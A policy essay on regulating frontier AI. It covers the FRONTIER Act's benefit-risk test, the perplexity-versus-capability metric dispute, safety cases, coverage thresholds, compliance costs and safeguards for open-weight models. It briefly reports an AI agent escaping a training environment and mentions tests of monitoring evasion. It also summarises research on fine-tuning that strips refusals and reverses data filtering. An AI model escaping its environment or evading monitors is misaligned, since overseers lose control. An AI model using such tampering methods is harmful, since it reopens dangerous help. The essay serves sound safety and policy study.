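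The same arithmetic supports much stronger conclusions when a test can be repeated. If a model gives no usable help in 3,000 independent attempts, the result rules out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for attempts of that kind. It doesn't cover an attacker who uses a technique the testers never tried.

### The FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefit and risk

The FRONTIER Act defines its required outcome in terms of catastrophic risk itself. Risk mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would apply this test to each very large developer.

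The assessor would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is with the safeguards in place, how bad it would be, and how much good the model will do. They would also need a common unit, because the benefits may be saved working hours and the harm may be deaths. The FRONTIER Act limits the harms that count to single incidents above its threshold for deaths, injuries or damage, and to certain causes, such as help with a weapon that isn't publicly available or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition places no similar limits on the benefits.

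Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has benefits of $20 billion a year and two competent assessors agree that its main danger is an epidemic that would cost $10 trillion. The first thinks the safeguards leave a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. The second puts the chance at 1 in 200, so the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Ten years without an epidemic would barely help to settle the disagreement, because the first assessor would have given that outcome a 99.9% chance and the second 95%.

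The assessors could disagree even if they shared the same probability. The definition doesn't specify whether the benefits are everything people gain from the model or only what they couldn't get from another one. If rival models could supply 95% of the $20 billion, this model adds only $1 billion, and the first assessor would find that the benefits only equal the risks instead of comfortably exceeding them. The definition also doesn't set a period for counting benefits and risks. And it requires assessors to consider probability and magnitude but doesn't require them to multiply the two, so an assessor who thinks society should pay extra to avoid a disaster could reasonably demand more protection.

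Counting total benefits would favour the firm with the most customers. Suppose an established developer's model has benefits of $100 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $50 billion, while a smaller rival's has benefits of $5 billion and an expected loss of $10 billion. The established developer would pass and the rival would fail, even though the rival's expected loss is one-fifth as large. The test would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would spare most newcomers at first. But a firm that had just crossed the thresholds would be competing with much larger ones.

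The same test can also be too weak. Once a popular model's benefits exceed its risks, it doesn't require the developer to add another safeguard, however cheap. British workplace law handles this better. It requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", so an employer can't refuse an inexpensive precaution just because the factory is very profitable.

The bill gives officials ways to narrow these disagreements. An organisation applying for an IVO licence must submit its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary for AI Security must find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, which could specify the time period, the value of the harms and how to treat benefits available elsewhere. King would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, supply shared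 methods, which would let assessors at least start from the same measurements. Without common assumptions, a developer could choose the most optimistic assessor.

The threat of losing a licence wouldn't prevent this by itself. An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it reported the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice. But if an IVO underestimates a small probability, probably nothing will happen to prove it wrong.

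### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, two of the leading developers argued publicly about a single number for comparing models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model predicts one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and gives each possible next token a probability. Testers take a text the model hasn't seen, record the probability *pᵢ* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average over all *N* tokens:

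log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the log-perplexity is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss when they measure it after the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

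Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI, because most other techniques merely harness the intelligence produced in the first stage of training. He published OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where the company stands. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its internal source code, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the company expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

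On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence, AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Their proposal appears in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes its two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. Progress would be measured by perplexity, which the company calls the "closest approximation of model IQ". The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

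Altman and Brockman want shared limits so that cautious developers don't fall behind. They report that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But as Constantin notes, they don't state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

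Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. He objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good results. The first three columns below pair OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), while the two limits are invented.

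| Model | Loss | Capability score | If no loss may be below 0.89 | If no score may exceed 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The limit on loss stops GPT-4.5 and allows o3, which has the highest score in the table, while the limit on capability scores stops o3 and allows GPT-4.5. The choice of metric would therefore decide whether a developer that relied on a larger first stage or one that relied on reinforcement learning had to stop. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

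His second objection is that developers could easily game the number, because changes such as a different training method could worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). His third is that a limit on the first stage would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports Anthropic's concern that developers could use the time below a limit to find better training methods.

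Mowshowitz had raised similar doubts before Kaplan replied. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he observes that OpenAI's first-stage figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit based on them would have missed most of the company's progress. He also warns that scores depend on the training data and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log loss of 12. If one divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 8, their losses per token are 1.2 and 1.5. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but each developer now measures loss on its own data, so the heights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves aren't comparable.

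Some informed people still support perplexity as a metric. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural metric for many possible schemes to slow development. A colleague of hers, speaking personally, prefers it to computing power as a measure because much of the recent progress came from using the same computing power more efficiently.

Kaplan's alternative has three parts: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. This proposal covers more of what matters, but it could also codify one firm's practices. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model card, explains that Anthropic's internal index relies mostly on its own benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores. If a law adopted Anthropic's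 index, every developer would be judged on tasks that Anthropic had chosen and only Anthropic knew well.

The evidence that each company prefers the metric that suits it is weak. OpenAI's loss has fallen quickly in 2026, so a limit on loss would restrict OpenAI too, and the published curves don't show which company is ahead.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer useful tests for any such measure. They want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The limit should actually slow progress, hold up when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and be something reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply. If Kaplan is right about gaming, perplexity does badly on the second test when it is the only limit. It would do better as one of several triggers for a full assessment. A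 model could qualify if its loss were low enough or its capability score high enough, with neutral testers holding the data for both. A developer that made its loss look worse would then gain little, because the capability score could still trigger the assessment.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, and the regulator can reject the explanation. A safety case requirement falls between a process rule and an outcome rule, because the developer must write a document that shows it has achieved a result.

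For an AI model, the main claim might be that the model doesn't noticeably increase a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. The developer divides this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A developer that relies on a classifier would argue that the model can provide dangerous information, but that the classifier catches requests for it and staff will detect and repair failures quickly. A developer that removed dangerous material from its training data would argue that the model lacks this information and that users can't easily restore it. Both developers support the same main claim in different ways, and a reviewer can examine each step separately.

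In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite being capable, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The EU's code of practice already asks for a similar argument. Before releasing a model, a signatory must justify in detail why its risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. Describing those conditions is valuable because officials then know when to reconsider whether the risks are acceptable.

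The cost to a small developer depends on which argument it needs to make. If its model does badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, an argument from inability may take only a few pages and some test results. If its model is as capable as the leaders' models, the developer needs evidence about its safeguards, staff and monitoring, and has fewer customers to spread the expense across. Regulators could help by publishing successful cases that used different methods.

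Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. For example, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, after its safety case had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A regulator can reduce this bias by paying a separate team to write the case that the system is unsafe.

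Safety cases also have trouble supporting claims of very small probabilities, because the argument itself may be wrong. If an argument depends on four steps, each independently 90% likely to be right, it has only a 66% chance of being right overall. Even a much stronger argument limits how low a risk a developer can credibly claim. Suppose a case concludes that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 50. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0011, or about 1 in 900, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. Oil platform engineers can at least check parts of their arguments against decades of records on pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable records.

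### Where an outcome requirement would work now

Safeguards against misuse are the best place to start. Independent attackers can test them repeatedly, developers can pass using different methods, and a regulator can choose the test questions and how much effort the attackers make without consulting the market leader's design. Passing should not excuse a developer that later learns of a weakness, so the law would also need to require developers to monitor their models and repair the safeguards. A regulator can test part of the protection of model weights in the same way, by hiring people to try to steal them. But no hired team can fully imitate a hostile government, so rules on access and staff would still be necessary.

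The law still has to rely on process for loss of control, the risks of a developer's internal use of its own models, and residual risk as a whole. A developer can document its safety case, let outsiders challenge it, report incidents promptly and revise the case when its assumptions fail. The regulator can reject a weak case, but it should not claim to have measured the probability of disaster. When an IVO weighs benefits against catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, its report should therefore give a range of estimates and the assumptions behind them, so that a second assessor can see where it disagrees. As better tests become available, the Under Secretary could use the bill's yearly review of framework requirements to replace particular process duties with measured ones.

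## Which developers should the rules cover, and what does compliance cost a newcomer?

Lawmakers first have to specify which developers the law covers. They have used or proposed four triggers: the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI development, and what the model can do.

Laws measure computing power in arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European Union's threshold and a thirtieth of the usual American one.

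The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", the AI Act's strictest class for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). *Annex XIII* (European Union, 2024) lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the amount of computation, which it can express as an estimated training cost. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model isn't that capable (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

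California's and New York's rules both start at 10²⁶ operations and reserve most duties for developers above the same revenue threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). New York originally defined large developers by their spending on computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature replaced this with California's revenue test. Illinois chose the same revenue figure, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

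| Law or bill | Models covered | Extra test for the heavier duties | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | None | The Commission, up or down |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year | The legislature, with yearly advice from officials |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |
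| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | The Under Secretary can raise them, but only Congress can lower them |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | The same |

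Under California's law, officials who review its definitions must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power meets the first two criteria well because developers plan their training runs in advance. Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Development spending is a better guide to what a company might build, though it depends on how accountants classify it. Capability is closest to what the public cares about, but nobody knows it until the model exists, and tests can underestimate it.

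The Commission's research service has suggested using a model's number of users as another indicator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This would suit harms that grow with a model's popularity, but it would be a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, which needs only one user.

### Three firms under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also write and follow a framework, register, and hire an auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), which reports on the developer at least every six months.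 A developer falls into one of the upper two tiers only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test for that tier.

Suppose three firms have each trained a model above the computing threshold. All their figures are invented and cover the last 36 months.

| Firm | Revenue | AI development spending | Tier | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $80 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Yearly audit and an IVO |
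| Birch | $4 billion | $12 billion | Large | Yearly audit only |
| Cedar | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion | Lowest | None |

Birch's spending exceeds the top tier's threshold, but its revenue falls $1 billion short, so no IVO has to assess it, even though its model could be as capable as Alder's. An auditor would confirm that Birch had followed its own framework, but nobody outside the company would have to judge whether the framework was any good.

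This gap is widest for the fastest-growing firms, because a new developer usually spends heavily before it earns much. A company that had raised $15 billion but not yet sold anything would be in the lowest tier, which does not require even a framework. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend its model in an emergency, but would have less information for recognising one.

The bill's sponsors describe it differently. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin praises the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" and sparing start-ups. Birch has made such investments. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors' June draft would have required all large frontier developers to retain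 an IVO, but the July bill limited this duty to the new top tier. If that tier had no revenue test, it would cover Birch without affecting Cedar.

The two tests can classify Cedar differently. If it earned $600 million in the last calendar year, it is a large developer under California's law and has to publish a framework. Under the federal bill it would not have to, because its spending is $100 million below the threshold. The sponsors' summary for the U.S. House of Representatives lists California's law among those the bill is meant to displace. If the bill did displace it, Cedar would no longer need a framework.

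The spending test also counts security and evaluation as development spending, so a firm just below $1 billion could push itself into a higher tier by testing its model more thoroughly. Few firms would skip an important test for this reason, but Congress could easily leave safety work out of the total.

### A threshold that can only go up

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but may not lower them. Yet the bill's criteria could justify a change in either direction. Under those criteria, the Under Secretary is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency can make a lower computing threshold necessary, because it lets developers build equally capable models with less computing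 power.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. If that pace continued for two years, the longest the bill allows between reviews, computing needs would halve three times, and a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵. That is still above the EU's threshold but far below the American one, and the Under Secretary could not bring the model under the rules. The Under Secretary also could not lower the revenue threshold to cover Birch.

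One argument for letting officials narrow the law's coverage but not widen it is that investors in a small developer know an official can't suddenly bring it under the law. Leading models also use more computing power over time, so a fixed threshold gradually covers ordinary models that pose little danger. The EU already has this problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and letting providers rebut the presumption it creates.

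Congress could give entrants most of this certainty without forbidding reductions in the threshold. The bill already delays any new threshold for at least 180 days after publication and applies it only to later obligations. For a reduction, Congress could require a longer delay and published evidence that models below the old threshold had become dangerous.

### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as software that sorts job applications. Checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies produced the underlying figures by estimating how long each task would take and multiplying the hours by wages. Negotiators added the rules on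 general-purpose models later, so these estimates don't cover them.

The same researchers estimated that a firm without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used these figures to argue that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 to put one high-risk system into use. That is 4% of annual turnover for a firm with a turnover of €10 million. The CEPS researchers objected that only a firm starting from nothing would pay so much, because many firms already had a quality system or met some of the requirements.

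Their objection is fair, but it also explains why the same rule costs a newcomer more. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires what those firms already do adds little to their costs, while a newcomer has to pay the full cost of compliance.

Forecasts of compliance costs can also be far too low. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made American public companies assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected this to cost each company an average of $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees. In a 2005 survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, the average cost in the first year was $4.36 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered mostly large companies and included auditors'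 fees. Its respondents also had an incentive to report high costs.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, provides better evidence on small firms. It reported in 2006 that public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. In 2010 Congress exempted the smallest companies from the outside check on their controls, though their managers must still assess those controls themselves.

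None of these figures measures the cost of testing a frontier model, which may involve biologists and weeks of trying to break its safeguards. Suppose this testing costs each of the three invented firms $12 million a year. Alder spends an average of $20 billion a year on AI development, so compliance takes 0.06% of its budget. It takes 0.3% of Birch's $4 billion and 4% of Cedar's $300 million.

Cost is therefore a weak reason to exempt Birch from independent assessment. Cedar has a stronger case, because 4% of its budget could pay for considerable research. The difference between its burden and Alder's could also let Alder profit by raising its rivals' costs. The true gap may be smaller, since an assessor would have less to examine at a firm with one model and 60 employees. It would be larger if Alder already did most of the required work.

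### Can a small developer be dangerous?

In its findings, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also accepted that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

DeepSeek's V3 shows that computing power and cost can be poor guides to a model's capability. The company reported that V3 scored close to OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks after a final training run that cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and nobody has shown that V3 could help cause a catastrophe. But a cheaply trained model with dangerous capabilities would also fall below the American thresholds.

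A developer can also save money through distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The earlier version of New York's law covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law has no such provision. It also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, regardless of what their models can do.

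Supporters of exemptions can reply that the largest developers usually reach a new capability first. By the time a small firm catches up, the leaders' tests may have shown that the capability is harmless, or society may have had time to prepare. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, because software companies can fix the flaws that leading models find. It is much less persuasive for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than a copy of a model does. Even if the leaders find that a capability is dangerous and guard it well, a later model with the same capability and no safeguards is still dangerous.

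A small market share isn't enough to justify an exemption either. Suppose Alder's safeguards leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and five exempt firms each leave a 1 in 1,000 chance. The exempt firms would then account for about 98% of the total risk, even if hardly anyone used their models.

Making every small developer prove its safety in the same detail as Alder would be wasteful. A law could use a fairly low computing threshold to decide which models need a short screening test for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model clearly lacked those capabilities would have little more to do, but one whose model had them would have to meet the same limit on residual risk as Alder, whatever its revenue. The law could use revenue and spending to decide how much paperwork a firm must do and who pays for the tests. The screening test would have to be reliable, because a model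 that wrongly passed it would escape further scrutiny.

### Cutting costs without allowing more risk

Removing duplicate paperwork is the easiest saving to justify, because it saves staff time without changing what a developer has to find out about its model. In California, a developer can meet the transparency requirement with the system card, or model description, that it already publishes. The state can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York has a similar provision but asks for a copy of each federal report. A small firm could also file a shorter description of its governance, since it has fewer committees to describe, as long as it supplies full test results.

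Later deadlines are harder to justify, because they can leave people unprotected. Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but the audits don't begin until 2028. California's SB 53 doesn't require audits in its final form. An earlier version did, but delayed them until 2030 so that the small AI auditing industry could grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

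The FRONTIER Act's deadlines favour incumbents. Developers that already qualify as large when the bill becomes law would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. A firm that qualified after the first year would have only 90 days. It could anticipate crossing the threshold, because the bill counts spending over 36 months, but it might still have trouble hiring staff and finding an auditor in time.

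The shortage of IVOs could be worse. The deadline for very large developers depends on when the government first licenses an IVO that can take on a client. If Alder and its largest rivals hired the few good IVOs at once, a firm that crossed the threshold later could struggle to find one within 90 days. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report on this market every year. Those reports might reveal a shortage, but they wouldn't fix it.

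A fairer schedule would give a new entrant the same year to write its framework and prepare for an audit. The entrant would still have to test its first covered model for dangerous capabilities before release, because delaying the tests would increase the risk that the law permits.

Publicly funded testing would help Cedar with its largest expense. A government laboratory could run the screening test for free, using the same questions for every developer, so a small firm wouldn't need its own team of biologists. Governments would have to hire many more people to do this. The EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The slow approval of new medical devices suggests that a long queue could hurt a newcomer more than a fee would, so the laboratory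 would need deadlines and enough staff to meet them.

Developers could also share some of the cost of testing. If several small firms paid for one set of biological tests, each would save money, and officials could compare the results. The firms should not choose the pass mark, since they would all benefit from an easy one.

Lowering fees doesn't raise the permitted risk as long as the government replaces the money and does the same work. New York will divide the cost of administering its law among large developers in "pro rata shares", but the clause doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the state's AI office costs $10 million a year and five developers pay for it. Each would pay $2 million if the shares were equal, but a developer with 1% of the group's combined revenue would pay $100,000 if the shares were based on revenue. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers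 enough to cover the cost of the register, with no discount for smaller ones. Those fees would probably be modest compared with the cost of hiring evaluators, so a discount would help a newcomer much less than free testing would.

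## How can the same safety rules apply to open-weight models?

A company that runs its model as a service keeps the weights on its own computers and can see every request. Many common safeguards depend on that control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once anyone can download the weights, users can delete the filters around the model, train it to stop refusing requests and pass copies to others. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

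A rule that requires one of these safeguards by name excludes open-weight developers, however safe their models are. California's vetoed SB 1047 had this problem at first because it required developers to be able to shut a model down. After open-source developers objected, the legislature limited the duty to copies the developer controls. Developers could then comply, but shutting down their own copies doesn't protect the public once other people have the weights. Standards writers would do better to ask what each safeguard is for and what a developer could do before release to serve the same purpose.

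| Safeguard on a hosted model | Purpose | After the weights are public | Possible substitute before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Block dangerous help | Users can remove them | Filter the training data so that the model lacks the knowledge |
| Usage monitoring | Discover misuse and new attacks | Works only on copies the developer hosts | Offer the model as a service first and study how people use it |
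| Customer checks and account suspension | Keep dangerous abilities from dangerous people | Impossible | Publish a version without those abilities and keep the full one for vetted customers |
| Updates | Repair weaknesses that people find later | The developer can publish a new version, but nobody has to use it | Test the model after deliberate modification, with a margin for better attacks |
| Withdrawal | End the harm from a model that proves dangerous | The developer can remove its own download, but copies remain | Release in stages and delay the weights until the evidence is good enough |
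| Secrecy of weights | Stop thieves from stripping out safeguards | Nothing is left to protect | Show that the model is safe without any safeguard that users can remove |

Some of these substitutes are weak. Staged release gives a developer time and information, but a careful attacker can wait until the weights are available to download. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's server, but attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part. Releasing the model in encrypted form would let the developer keep more control, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. Companies that host open-weight models could also pool reports of misuse, but those reports would not cover what an attacker does with a private copy. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership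 tops 120* (2026) describes the alliance's similar proposal for security incidents.

Releasing one version and holding back another is more promising. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model. The developer can remove that part from the public version and offer the complete model only to trusted users. This works only if people can't easily put the knowledge back.

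### How long does filtering last?

In the best-known test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about biology that could help with weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training and did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities.

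The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. However, the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon.

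Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Another defence blocked this, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. However, they note that a person who can search for the text could also read it without the model's help.

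Although the *Deep Ignorance* filter resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable text and the skill to use it could reverse the filter for less than $100 of computing. They also experimented on models that predict the properties of proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance. Even for their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost about $80. A safeguard can therefore be more than ten times as durable as the alternatives and still be cheap to undo. Obtaining the data may be harder than paying for the computing, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

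Newer methods do better, at least in small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power to about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than any they trained.

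Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence by repeatedly training the model to be worse at medical text while it learned everything else. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But the original training used about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 21 billion tokens, so the attacker needed only about 0.01% as much text as the developer.

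These numbers also depend heavily on the test. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens, while the one that Glarou and Jaggi started from failed after 100,000. The models differed in size and subject, and one study tested how well they answered questions while the other tested how well they predicted text. A law that required safeguards to withstand a certain number of tokens would also need to specify the test, or developers could choose the one that made their safeguard look strongest.

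Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is much less durable than filtering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found at least one modification for each that largely undid its refusals while preserving most of its abilities. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, and the attacker decides how long to continue. A developer's report that its safeguards survived a short attack is therefore weak evidence that they would withstand a determined attacker.

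### Testing the worst version of a model

Users can modify an open-weight model, so its safety depends on the most dangerous version they could realistically make. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build that version of gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then used OpenAI's own methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

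In biology, the modified model beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the others. The two models were about equal on average on four other tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. In hacking, every version scored below o3 or matched it, and none could complete the more realistic simulated attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability, and concluded that the modified gpt-oss was too.

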